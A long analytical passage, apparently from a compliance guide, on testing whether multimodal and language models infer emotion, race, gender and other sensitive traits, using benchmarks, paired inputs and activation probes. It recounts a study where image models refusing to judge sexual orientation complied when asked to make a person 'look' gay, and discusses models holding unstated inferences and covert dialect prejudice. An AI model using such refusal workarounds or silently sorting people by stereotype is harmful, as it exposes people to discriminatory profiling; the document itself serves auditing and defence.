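Scores for recognizing facial expressions vary so much that a single low score means little. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested general models on several collections of photographs. Gemini 2.5 Flash and three openly available models identified more than 60% of the expressions, while GPT-4o and GPT-5 identified less than 25%. Such collections usually have seven or eight possible answers, so random guessing would score 13% or 14%.

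GPT-4o did far better in other studies. In *Reading Smiles*, it was the most accurate of 11 models on AffectNet, a collection that the other benchmark also used. On the photographs of eyes in *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts*, it chose the right word from four options 90% of the time, compared with 71% for the average person. That test has circulated for more than two decades, so the model may have seen the answers, but it also scored 83% to people's 62% on a newer version with more diverse faces.

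*Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition* attributes most of the errors by GPT-4o and GPT-5 to blurry images that didn't give the models enough detail. This may be right, but a model that has learned to avoid judging faces might also reply that a picture is too unclear. The prompts also differed, since *Reading Smiles* gave GPT-4o more detailed instructions than the other models. Whatever the cause, a developer who ran only the first benchmark would have reached the wrong conclusion about GPT-4o.

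### Race and the other listed attributes

Race is the best-tested attribute on the list in point (g). In Atabuzzaman and Thomas's test, InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B assigned 69% and 68% of faces to the labelled group when the photographs included some background. Guessing among the seven groups would have scored 14%. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) used the same groups and found accuracies between 57% and 67% for four larger general models. A conventional image classifier that the researchers trained for the task also reached 67%, so general models can match a specialised tool without special training.

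Accuracy is higher when the groups are fewer and broader. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) trained a small classifier on the output of a general model's image encoder, and the classifier sorted faces into four ethnic groups with 96% accuracy. The answers came from the classifier rather than the model itself, but the encoder's output clearly contains the information, so fine-tuning would probably enable the model to make the inference itself.

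By contrast, a face or voice may contain little real information about a person's religion, political opinions or trade union membership. A developer who wants to claim that its model cannot infer these traits will probably have to build its own test, and failure on that test would be harder to interpret. A model that cannot tell Catholics from Protestants by their faces may fail because faces don't show the difference, but it might still give an answer.

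### Personal attributes from text

Inferences from text alone matter to a developer who fears that a court will extend point (f) beyond biometric data. They also show how much a model can learn from the words in a recording.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first comprehensive study of whether language models could infer personal attributes from text that users supply. It found that they could, on a scale not previously possible, and that neither anonymising the text nor safety training gave effective protection.

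More recent models can also infer personal attributes from pictures. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) tested six models on 12 attributes in synthetic data, first with text and then with matching images. For sex, Gemini scored 99.8 out of 100, and several models scored above 95 when they had images, though text alone was less reliable. Every model scored below 6 for income. People disclose their income less often, so the low scores may reflect missing clues as much as an inability to make the inference.

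In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) converted Reddit comments into numbers and trained simple classifiers on them. The classifiers predicted a commenter's gender and age group, and whether the commenter was American, more accurately than always guessing the most common answer. A developer of a large language model would have trouble arguing that its much more capable system cannot do the same.

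### Why refusal is not inability

Developers often train models to decline requests for sensitive inferences and report the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI's August 2024 system card for GPT-4o was an early example for voice. It covered "ungrounded inference", meaning guesses about traits that the sound of a speaker cannot support, such as race, religious beliefs or sexual preference. The model was supposed to refuse to make these guesses but give cautious answers about traits that a voice can plausibly reveal, such as an accent. An early version responded correctly 60% of the time, and the released version did so 84% of the time.

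This is progress on the safeguard claim, but it is not evidence for or against the inability claim. The score counts a refusal as a success, so it rises as the model learns to refuse, whether or not the model's ability changes. OpenAI did not report how accurate the model's guesses were. Emotion was not on the list of ungrounded inferences, so a high score would not have helped the provider of a meeting assistant show compliance with point (f).

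A model that refuses every request to make an inference may still be able to make it. In *MMDT* (2025), Claude and Gemini refused every request to predict a person's age or ethnicity from a photograph, while GPT-4V was the best at predicting such attributes. Claude and Gemini could probably make these predictions too, since much smaller models do so with 68% or 69% accuracy.

*Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) describes a way around refusals that requires no technical skill. The researchers asked image models from Google and OpenAI whether the person in a photograph was gay or straight, and the models consistently declined, typically saying that appearance does not reveal sexual orientation. When shown two people and asked which was more likely to be gay, the models still refused more than 90% of the time. But when told to make a person "look" gay or straight, Google's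 model almost always complied, and OpenAI's complied with 70% to 83% of requests.

The researchers then trained classifiers to tell the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones. The classifiers were right 83% to 88% of the time, compared with about 50% when both sets came from the same instruction. The models therefore have a consistent visual stereotype of gay people, even though they answer that one cannot see the difference. They could use this stereotype to make a prejudiced guess about someone's orientation, but the result does not show that they could identify anyone's real orientation.

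When given the same request more than once, OpenAI's model sometimes refused and sometimes complied. A tester who asks only once may record a refusal when the model would have complied on a second attempt, so each request needs several runs.

A developer can test a version of the model from before it was trained to decline, or fine-tune the released version on harmless examples until it answers such questions freely. Outsiders usually can't do either. If either version identifies emotions from voices, the refusals were only a safeguard, and the developer should claim that the model has a safeguard, not that it is unable to make the inference.

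### Bad inferences are still inferences

Scientists disagree about whether emotions can be read from a face or voice, and some developers may also be tempted to argue that their model cannot infer emotions this way because nobody can. One tradition, associated with the psychologist Paul Ekman, holds that a few basic emotions have typical expressions that people recognise across cultures. Critics led by Lisa Feldman Barrett replied in a 2019 review that people often feel angry without scowling and often scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. Many researchers accept that expressions carry some information but doubt that software can reliably name what a particular person feels.

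The dispute doesn't help the developer, because the AI Act's preamble gives weak science as a reason for restricting emotion recognition. It mentions limited reliability and how expressions vary between cultures, between situations and even within one person. Point (f) sets no minimum accuracy for the systems it covers. A rule that covered only accurate systems would protect an employee from correct assessments but not from false ones, which may harm her more.

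Accuracy figures in this field rarely measure whether an inference is true. The labels in eNTERFACE'05 are the emotions that sentences were written to express, and those in MELD are the emotions that annotators perceived in actors' performances. Neither dataset records what anyone felt. Atabuzzaman and Thomas similarly warn that their scores for race measure agreement with annotators' impressions of a face, not with how people identify themselves. A score of 76% on IEMOCAP therefore means that a model usually gives the dataset's answer, not that it correctly identifies what three out of four people feel. That may be just as useful to an employer who wants to know who sounded annoyed.

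Models also make judgements that have no basis. In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) showed models real faces and asked about things such as the person's qualifications, illness or dangerousness. The weakest model answered 99% of the questions that the picture could not settle. In Atabuzzaman and Thomas's tests, one model labelled 84% of Southeast Asian faces and 63% of Latino faces as East Asian. It was usually wrong about these groups, but it was still sorting people by race from their faces.

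A provider can fairly object that a model has inferred nothing from biometric data if it picks "angry" or "calm" without regard to the voice. The inability test should therefore measure whether the answers depend on the voice, as well as whether they are correct. The tester can keep the words the same, change only the tone and compare the answers. Some models give different answers to the same recording, so the tester should also play each recording several times and check that changing the tone changes the answers more than repetition does.

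GLM-4-Voice shows why accuracy alone is not enough. When Jing and Laban added recordings to the transcripts from eNTERFACE'05, the model changed 34% to 38% of its answers. Its accuracy fell from 69% to 63% with the short prompt and hardly changed with the longer one. In a staff meeting, the model would label employees partly by how they sound, often wrongly. A provider who looked only at the accuracy scores might conclude that it cannot infer emotions from voices.

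## Testing from outputs alone whether the model infers unasked

A model that recognises anger when asked may not do so while writing minutes. The non-occurrence claim is about what the model does while writing the minutes, and a tester can't check it by asking about anger, because that question would request the inference. The tester has to look for signs of the inference in answers to other requests. This requires only access to the finished product, so a regulator or a customer can do it, not just the developer.

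Testers can check in two ways whether a model infers a personal attribute unasked. They can ask an indirect question whose answer depends on the attribute and see what the model assumes. They can also send pairs of inputs that differ only in a cue to the attribute, such as a name or tone of voice, and compare the outputs.

### Why asking for a guess is a poor test

*DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly. The researchers gave 18 models 212 everyday questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and had each model guess the writer's gender, race, income, location and education. They had removed every question with a name, a pronoun or another explicit clue, so the right response was always to decline. The prompt made declining harder because it listed two options for each attribute, neither of which was "unknown".

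Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok-4 and GPT-4.1 mini guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Some models guessed only certain traits. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rarely guessed race or gender but guessed education for more than 95% of the questions. The typical guess was a white, well-educated man with a high income who lived in a city. Panda and colleagues then told the models not to rely on stereotypes and to answer "Unknown" if they found no clear clues. Guesses about race and gender nearly disappeared, and most of the remaining guesses were about education.

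These results show how readily a model guesses when someone tells it to. Grok-4 may not estimate anyone's race when it answers a question about cruises, and GPT-5 may estimate race but decline to report it. Telling a model to abstain would be a sensible safeguard against a curious manager, but it may change only what the model reports.

A follow-up experiment came closer to testing for unasked inference. For three of the models, the researchers compared the ordinary answer to each question with answers conditioned on a male or a female user. The ordinary answer was slightly closer in meaning to the version for the gender the model had guessed. When GPT-4.1 mini had guessed a man, for example, the average distance was 0.93 to the male version and 0.96 to the female one. Panda and colleagues conclude that models silently tailor their answers to the gender they infer. But the topic of the question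 could explain both results. If a model associates mutual funds with men, it will guess that a man asked about them, and its ordinary answer will resemble the one it would give a man, even if it never estimated the user's gender while answering.

### Indirect questions and revealed belief

For the user who mentioned the Eiffel Tower, Choi and colleagues suggested the question about renewing a driving licence. It doesn't ask the model to guess the user's nationality, but the model can't give useful directions without assuming a country. A model's revealed belief is what its answers to such questions show it assumes about the user.

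To run such a test, the tester writes two versions of a conversation, one with a cue to the attribute and one without, and adds the same indirect questions to both. Each question should go to a fresh copy of the conversation, so that one answer cannot influence the next. The tester then records which group each answer implies, counting answers that imply none separately. If answers imply the cued group more often in the version with the cue, the cue caused the difference.

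Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, ran this test with 14,000 simulated conversations on three models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The conversations covered 13 groups, defined by age, gender, race or socio-economic status. The simulated user opened with a greeting, which sometimes stated their group, and then talked for six rounds about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The examples they mentioned were either neutral, like bread, or stereotypical of a group, like miso soup for Asian users. At the end, the researchers asked either a direct question, such as "What is my race?", or an indirect one.

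When the user had not stated a group, stereotypes hardly affected answers to direct questions, and no model named the stereotyped group more than 2% of the time. Stereotypes affected answers to indirect questions more, though only for some groups and models. After a conversation full of stereotypically Asian items, the researchers asked Llama for a story about the user attending a festival from the user's culture, and it described Korean street food and K-pop.

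Some inferences persisted even after the user had stated a different identity. When a user told Gemma he was a man and then discussed stereotypically female hobbies, its indirect answers became more likely to treat him as a woman. Depending on the combination of genders, the stereotyped gender appeared in an additional 8% to 26% of answers. Only Gemma's answers changed this consistently, but measurements of internal states suggested that all three models made wrong assumptions about gender.

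The models also retained information that they did not state. At the end of neutral conversations where users had given their age, all three models' internal probabilities still favoured the right age group about 90% of the time. But Gemma mentioned that group in only 38% of its answers to indirect questions about age. Another 56% mentioned no age group, and almost none mentioned only a wrong one. As the conversation went on, OLMo increasingly refused to answer or left out the user's group. A tester who took these refusals and omissions as evidence that the model had no estimate would often be wrong.

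Indirect questions can also cause the inference they are meant to detect. Nobody can write about a festival from "my culture" without choosing a culture, so Llama may have made its assumption only in response to that request. Testers can better check the non-occurrence claim with questions that the model could answer without inferring the attribute. For example, a tester of the meeting assistant could ask "Who should I talk to before the next meeting?" and see whether the model names Ana more often when she agreed in a sharp voice than when she said the same words calmly.

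### Paired inputs

That test of Ana's voice is also a paired test. The tester starts with base prompts that resemble real use and writes two versions of each that differ only in the cue. Before running them, the tester chooses an outcome that is easy to score, such as a yes or no, a recommended salary, or whether the minutes mention an objection. The tester then gives the model the two versions in separate conversations, preferably several times each, subtracts one version's result from the other's within each pair, and averages the differences. Subtracting within pairs removes the variation between base prompts, some of which lead to higher salaries or more warnings whatever the cue.

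An average can hide changes that go in opposite directions. If a cue raises the recommended salary in half the pairs and lowers it by the same amount in the rest, the average difference is zero even though every answer changed. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports the average size of the change regardless of direction. That figure will be above zero for any model whose answers to the same prompt vary, even if the cue has no effect, so the tester has to compare it with how much the answers change when the same prompt is repeated.

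### Dialect prejudice

The best-known paired test concerns dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) used 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into standard American English, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". They put each version into prompts that never mentioned race, such as "a person who says ... tends to be", and measured the probability the model assigned to adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent" as the next word.

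Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models, of which GPT-4 was the most advanced. The models' associations with African American English were more negative than any stereotype of African Americans recorded in a series of surveys that began in 1933. In imaginary trials where a defendant's words were the only evidence, the models convicted 69% of defendants who used the dialect and 62% of those who used standard English. These figures combine tweets matched for meaning with a second set that was not matched, so differences in content may explain part of the gap, although the researchers report consistent results for both sets.

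When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, the answers were much more favourable. Training on human feedback had improved these answers but had no clear effect on the associations with dialect. A model could therefore answer direct questions about race impeccably and still fail a paired test.

Later models still react to dialect, but the evidence is less clear. Kondapally and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and a small model from OpenAI's GPT-4 series rate the same tweets for 12 traits, such as politeness. When the models rated each tweet separately, the differences between the two versions were mostly small to moderate. When they rated both versions side by side, the differences usually grew, by 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3. The meeting assistant processes all the employees' voices in one recording, so testing one voice at a time could underestimate the effect.

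Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect in the prompt often made the bias worse, whereas the models in the 2024 study were more favourable when the prompt named a race. The two results may be compatible, since a dialect is a way of writing and a race is a group of people.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, applied the method to ten openly available models, using adjectives that a landlord, neighbour or roommate might use. All ten associated more negative adjectives with African American English than with standard English when judging a roommate, and nine did when judging a neighbour. The researchers then replaced the dialect difference with a trivial one, such as liking red or liking blue. Depending on the setting, the effect of dialect was only 1.03 to 1.51 times as large as the effect of the trivial difference. The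 consistent direction across models is hard to dismiss as noise, but a tester who had left out the trivial comparison would have greatly overestimated the effect.

### Does the model estimate anything about the person?

A cue about the user can change a model's answer because the model infers something about the person from it, or because the words themselves lead to different text. A changed answer therefore does not prove that the model formed an estimate of the user. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, by Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), treats this estimate as a step between the cue and the response, and one that nobody can change directly. A tester with access only to outputs can change the cue, but has to work out the estimate's role from the resulting answers.

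In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added the same questions about medicine, law, politics, state benefits and salaries to each of 8,011 real conversations from a public dataset. They compared the answers for users of different ethnicity, gender and age. For Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, the answers to Black and white users differed significantly on more than half of the questions in some fields. The researchers attribute the differences to hidden inferences about who the users are.

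*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) challenged this reading. The researchers repeated much of the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B, but recorded the models' actual answers instead of the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The statistically significant differences between groups were tiny. The most distinct groups received different answers to at most two questions out of 50, and salary recommendations that differed by $342 on average. With thousands of conversations, even differences this small can be statistically significant, so the two studies' results are compatible. Individual conversations, by contrast, could change the recommended salary by up to $20,000.

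The topic of the earlier conversation predicted these changes better than the user's group did. Users who had discussed luxury travel received higher salary recommendations, and those who had discussed job searches received lower ones. Younger people talk about job searches more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower recommendations. A model could produce this difference without estimating anyone's age.

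The models also seem to be poor at inferring users' characteristics from real conversations. Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, tried to identify seven characteristics of each user, but it did better than always guessing the most common answer only for gender and English proficiency. The smaller models in the 2025 study of simulated conversations had recognized miso soup and clothing design as cues, but the researchers had chosen those cues because they were stereotypical, and most real conversations have fewer such cues.

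This is a serious objection to treating every difference between groups as a hidden inference, but it does not show that models never make such inferences. Gemma's salary recommendations still differed by $1,483 on average between two users from the same group who had discussed the same topic, so much of the variation came from something other than group or topic. The experiment also used text, and its results may not apply to voices, from which models recognise some emotions fairly well.

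### Controls that separate the person from the wording

Testers can separate the effect of topic from that of group by varying the two independently. *Topics as Proxies* compared pairs of users who shared a topic, a group, both or neither. For Gemma, a different topic increased the average difference in salary by $173 to $194, while a different group increased it by $4 to $25. A tester can do the same with the meeting assistant by having calm and irritated speakers discuss the same agenda items.

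The tester should also include inputs that are unusual in the same way as the cue but do not point to the attribute. Hofmann and colleagues tried Appalachian English and text with random errors, and found that a general bias against dialects or non-standard spelling could not adequately explain their results. Abdullah and Orji are less certain about their own results. The harder a dialect was for the models to predict, the more strongly they associated it with negative adjectives, though four dialects are too few to establish a pattern. Nigerian Pidgin also raised the probability of "loud" and "quiet" by almost the same amount, which looks more like difficulty with the dialect than a judgment about the speaker.

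Testers can also compare different cues to the same attribute. If the model first estimates that a user is Black and then adapts its answer, a name, a dialect and an explicit statement should all shift the answer in the same direction. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2, using 14.8 million prompts that asked for medical, legal and salary advice. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one cue favoured Black users while another favoured white users. If the majority of cues is taken as correct, a tester who relied on a single cue would have got the direction of the racial difference wrong about a third of the time.

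Stated identity and dialect can have opposite effects on refusals. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B the same tasks on sensitive subjects, changing only how the request began. The models refused more often when users said they were Black, but almost never when the instruction was in African American English. The same estimate of race is unlikely to explain both effects. However, the dialect prompts were artificial and opened with phrases like "Yo, I'ma need some help", so their casual tone may have mattered more than the dialect.

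The tester can also ask the model, in a separate conversation, what it infers from each prompt. Tonneau and colleagues did this for race. GPT-5.2 recommended a salary about $1,239 higher when it had classified the user as Black rather than white, while the race that the cue was meant to signal was associated with a difference of only $238. This suggests that the model's estimate of race affects its advice, although the same wording might have caused both the classification and the higher salary. OLMo 2 never classified a user as Black because of dialect, but dialect changed its advice more than it changed any other model's. A developer could cite this as an effect of wording alone, though OLMo 2 may have had an estimate that it did not report.

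None of these controls is conclusive alone. The evidence that the model inferred an attribute is strong when different cues to the attribute have the same effect on the output, equally unusual inputs without such cues do not, and the effect remains when the topic is held constant.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the provider of the meeting assistant has actors record 2,000 short scenes in which an employee objects to a task. All numbers here are invented. The actors record each scene twice with the same words, once calmly and once with irritation, and the provider checks whether the minutes mention the objection. The minutes mention it for 1,640 of the calm recordings (82%) and 1,540 of the irritated ones (77%), a difference of 5 percentage points.

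The margin of error depends on the pairs in which the two results differ. In 220 pairs, only the calm version led to a mention, and in 120 pairs, only the irritated version did. At 95% confidence, the margin is 1.96 × √(220 + 120 − (220 − 120)² ÷ 2,000) ÷ 2,000, or about 1.8 percentage points. The confidence interval runs from 3.2 to 6.8 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

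But irritated people may also speak louder and faster, so the model may recognize fewer of their words. The actors therefore record a neutral replacement for the irritated version, with the same words, volume and length. Human listeners judge the speaker in it to be calm. The minutes for 1,560 of these recordings mention the objection.

| Comparison | Mention only in first | Mention only in second | Difference | 95% interval |
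|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm and irritated | 220 | 120 | 5.0 points | 3.2 to 6.8 |
| Calm and neutral replacement | 200 | 120 | 4.0 points | 2.3 to 5.7 |
| Neutral replacement and irritated | 170 | 150 | 1.0 point | −0.8 to 2.8 |

Most of the effect now seems to come from volume and speed. The last row isolates the effect of irritation. Its interval includes zero, so the provider has no good evidence that irritation itself changes the minutes. But the provider hasn't shown that irritation has no effect either, because an effect of up to 2.8 points remains plausible, which could mean many missing objections in a company with thousands of meetings.

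If the objection had instead appeared in the minutes for 1,630 of the neutral replacements, almost as often as for the calm recordings, volume and speed would explain very little. The remaining gap of 4.5 points would suggest that the model was responding to the emotion in the voice.

### Inferences that do not change the tested outputs

The provider in this example checked only whether the minutes mentioned the objection. The model might have mentioned it but described it less sympathetically, or assigned the speaker fewer tasks. The provider can test for these effects too, but if it tests 20 outcomes at 95% confidence, it should expect about one false alarm even if the voice has no effect. It should therefore decide beforehand which outcomes matter most and set a stricter threshold for the rest.

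Even testing a very long list of outcomes would miss some inferences. In the 2025 experiment by Neplenbroek and colleagues, a probe on Gemma's activations classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian content, compared with 7.4% of neutral ones. Gemma's answers to "What is my race?" gave almost no sign of this. The probe may have detected only the association between miso soup and Asia, but Gemma's answers could not show whether that was all. The researchers warn that not finding an influence for some groups does not mean there was none.

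If a model forms an estimate that never affects its answers, both versions of every pair will produce the same results, however many pairs the tester runs. Output tests can therefore provide strong evidence that a model makes an inference, but they cannot establish that it does not.

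## Reading an inference from the model's activations with probes

An estimate that never changes an answer may still show up in the model's activations, where researchers usually look for it with probes. Only people who run the model themselves can do this, which excludes most customers.

### How to train a probe

The tester first collects inputs with known labels, such as conversations with users of known age, or recordings marked "calm" and "irritated". The model processes each input while doing its ordinary task, and the tester saves the activations. Ten seconds of speech produce about 46 million activations in Gemma-4 12B, so the tester has to choose which ones to use. Testers commonly train a separate probe for each layer, using either the activations at the last token before the reply or an average over all the tokens.

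The usual probe is a logistic regression. It converts a list of activations, h, into a probability, p, that the label applies:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here w is a list with one weight for each activation, w · h is the sum of the activations multiplied by their weights, b is a constant, and e is about 2.718. Suppose h is (2, 0, 1), w is (1, −2, 0.5) and b is −1.5. Then w · h + b is 2 + 0 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 1, and p is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. The probe would classify this speaker as irritated, with moderate confidence. To fit the probe, a program adjusts the weights until the probabilities match the training labels as closely as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights so that a few unusual examples have less influence.

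The test should use people and topics that were absent from the training data. Otherwise, a probe can do well by recognising the voice of an actor who sounds irritated in most of her recordings, or by detecting overtime as a topic if most of the irritated scenes are about it. The tester should also use one group of people to choose the layer and another to measure the final accuracy, because among dozens of layers, some will score well on any one group by luck.

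### What the accuracy has to beat

A probe with enough weights can memorise its training examples, and then its accuracy depends more on the probe than on the model. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to measure this. They trained probes to read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary was randomly assigned one of 45 tags and kept it wherever it appeared. Because the tags were random, a probe could learn them only by memorising which tag went with which word.

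A linear probe like the one above scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between these scores selectivity. It was 26 points for the linear probe but only 4.5 for the network, so the network's high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Judging by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

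Linear probes can also be too powerful. *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (2025) used them to read race, age and gender from the activations of image networks. At one layer, a single linear classifier would have needed more than 101 million parameters, but the researchers had at most 128 pictures per group to train it, so they first reduced the resolution of the activations.

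For recordings of voices, the equivalent control is to give each speaker a random label and test the probe on other recordings of the same speakers. Shuffling the labels of individual recordings would be useless, because the training labels would then be unrelated to the test labels and any probe would score about 50%.

The second control is a classifier given only the raw input, such as the words of the conversation. It addresses the problem in Viegas's Rolls-Royce example, where a probe may detect only a word's association with wealth. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has already seen a benchmark's questions, requires both a random-label control and the strongest classifier that one can build from surface differences. If the text classifier does as well as the probe, the attribute was plain in the input, and the probe's success is no evidence that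 the model computed it. If the probe does much better, the model has probably done some of the inference. The text classifier should be the strongest available, because almost any probe would outperform a weak one.

In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) trained probes on three open language models to identify which racial or ethnic group a toxic statement was about, with about 75% accuracy on each model. One of the statements begins with the word "asians", so a simple word search would classify it correctly. The researchers also used clinical notes in which the patient's race was sometimes only implied, for example by the need for an interpreter. For white patients, the words most closely associated with the implied cases included "Russian", "Moscow" and "Polish". A probe labelled "white" may therefore have detected an association with Eastern Europe.

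### Another example with invented numbers

Suppose the provider of the meeting assistant wants to know whether the model represents irritation in a voice while it writes minutes. The numbers are again invented. Fifty actors record 2,000 scenes, each once calmly and once with irritation. They first improvise their words, then record both versions again using identical words. The model is instructed only to write the minutes, and the provider reads the activations at the last token of each recording. It trains the probe on 30 actors, uses ten more to choose the layer, and tests on the last ten, whose scenes cover new topics. The test set therefore has 800 recordings with improvised words and 800 with identical words.

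| Classifier | Improvised words | Identical words |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the activations | 91% | 78% |
| Classifier on the transcript | 88% | 50% |
| Classifier on volume, speed and pitch | 67% | 64% |
| Same type of probe, random label for each speaker | 57% | 56% |

A classifier that reads only the transcript does almost as well as the probe's 91%. Irritated actors chose words that showed it, and the probe may have detected only those words. On the Commission's reading, point (f) would not cover an inference from words.

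The 78% is more troubling for the provider. The transcript does not help predict this result, and simple measurements of the sound reach only 64%, so the activations seem to contain information about tone that volume, speed and pitch do not. The probe also did little better than guessing when it had to memorise speakers. The statistical margin of error on the 78% is about three points, but the real uncertainty is larger because there were only ten test speakers. The provider could still argue that a better sound classifier would have matched the probe. If the provider trains one and the gap remains, it should drop the non-occurrence claim and try to show that the estimate has no effect on the minutes.

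If the probe had scored 65% on the identical words, the provider could plausibly say that the activations encode only loudness and similar features, which any model needs to recognize speech.

### Asking the question while taking the reading

The provider in the example asked only for minutes. Many studies of what chatbots infer about their users instead measure an inference that the tester has asked for. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, added a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" to the end of each conversation and read the activations there. The next word should be an age, so the model has to estimate the user's age at that point, even if it had not done so before.

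The phrase suits the inability claim, where the aim is to get the model's best estimate, but it invalidates the test for the non-occurrence claim. The same problem affects *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), which found neurons in three audio models that matter for recognising particular emotions. Switching off the neurons for one emotion mainly harmed recognition of that emotion. But the models had been given the task of recognising emotions, so the result does not show whether those neurons matter when the models transcribe a meeting.

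Chen and colleagues also trained probes without the phrase. These probes were 91% to 96% accurate, compared with 94% to 98% for probes trained with it. Most of the information was therefore available before anyone asked for it, at least in the conversations used for training and testing. With real users, accuracy was only 78% after six turns.

A language model's activations at each token normally depend only on that token and earlier ones, so a question added at the end cannot change the activations before it. A tester who has added one can still probe those earlier activations. A question placed before the conversation or recording is worse, because it can affect the activations at every token that follows.

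### Gender, race and class from names and jobs

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, read activations without any such phrase. They wrote 2,500 messages in which users stated their gender (male or female), race (Black or white) and class (rich or poor), and trained probes on the activations at the last token of each message. Each message also mentioned somebody with different characteristics, such as a rich neighbour of a poor user, so that the probes would learn to identify the user's characteristics rather than the other person's. A quarter of the prompts were in languages other than English.

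The models were Magistral 24B, Qwen3 14B, GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo 2 1B. The researchers scored each probe by the chance that it would rank, for example, a randomly chosen woman as more likely to be female than a randomly chosen man, so guessing scores 0.5. At the best layer, the probes scored at least 0.99 for the three larger models and 0.92 for OLMo.

That alone would prove little, since the messages contained words like "woman", so the researchers then applied the same probes to messages that gave only a name or an occupation. For Magistral, the probes scored 0.989 on the gender typical of a first name and 0.984 on the race typical of a surname, according to US census records. For occupations, the three larger models' internal gender scores closely followed the share of women in each job, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.87, where 1 would mean the same order. Internal class scores followed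 hourly wages less closely, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.70.

This is much better evidence than a probe trained on names would provide. The probe learned only from sentences like "I'm a woman", so it could not have sorted surnames or jobs unless the models convert names, jobs and explicit statements into partly the same internal pattern. That pattern might still encode a word's association with women rather than an estimate of the user. The training messages also mentioned neighbours, which makes this less likely, but the messages with names and jobs mentioned only the user, so they could not test it.

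Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also steered the models by adding the race direction to the activations at varying strengths. When they asked a model to guess whether the user's parents came from France or Nigeria, its answer shifted from one country to the other. The direction therefore clearly affects the answer when someone requests a guess, but the evidence from ordinary requests is less direct. Given only the user's first name and asked to suggest a sport, GPT-OSS recommended dance, hip-hop and zumba twice as often for female-sounding names. The researchers changed the name in that test without steering the direction, so the name could have influenced the suggestion in some other way.

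### Emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues carried out the most thorough study of emotion in a commercial model. They cleaned their 171 emotion directions by removing patterns that also varied in emotionally neutral text. In most of their tests, they read the activations about two-thirds of the way through the model.

The directions responded to emotions that the messages did not name. The message "My dog passed away this morning after fourteen years together" strengthened the "sad" direction, and a message about a colleague who took credit for the user's work strengthened the "angry" direction. These readings came from the colon after the word "Assistant", the last token before the reply, where the activations reflect the upcoming reply as well as the user.

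To separate the two, the researchers wrote messages that call for a reply in a different mood, such as a complaint that the last answer was useless. They compared activations at the punctuation mark ending the user's message with those at the colon before the reply. On the user's message, the activations mostly followed the user's apparent emotion. At the colon, "loving" became stronger in every scenario, whatever the user felt. The readings at the two tokens were almost uncorrelated (0.11). The emotional tone of the reply correlated more strongly with the reading at the colon (0.87) than with the reading at the end of the user's message (0.59). Moving a probe by a few tokens can therefore make it measure the tone of the assistant's reply instead of the user's emotion.

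The researchers next had a model write dialogues between a human and an assistant whose emotions were chosen independently. They computed four sets of directions, for the emotions of each party during each party's turns. The directions for the speaker's emotions were nearly the same whether the human or the assistant was speaking, and so were the directions for the listener's emotions. But the speaker and listener directions were almost at right angles to each other, so one can infer next to nothing about a score on one from a score on the other. Replacing the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2" made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to represent emotions as belonging to the present speaker or the other speaker, without a separate representation for the user.

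An auditor who finds the direction for "irritated" in users' messages and then looks for it during the assistant's reply will measure the tone of the reply, and could easily mistake that for the user's mood. If the model still represents the user's irritation during the reply, it does so along a different direction. That direction also seems to include how the current speaker might react to the other's mood, so it doesn't measure the user's irritation alone.

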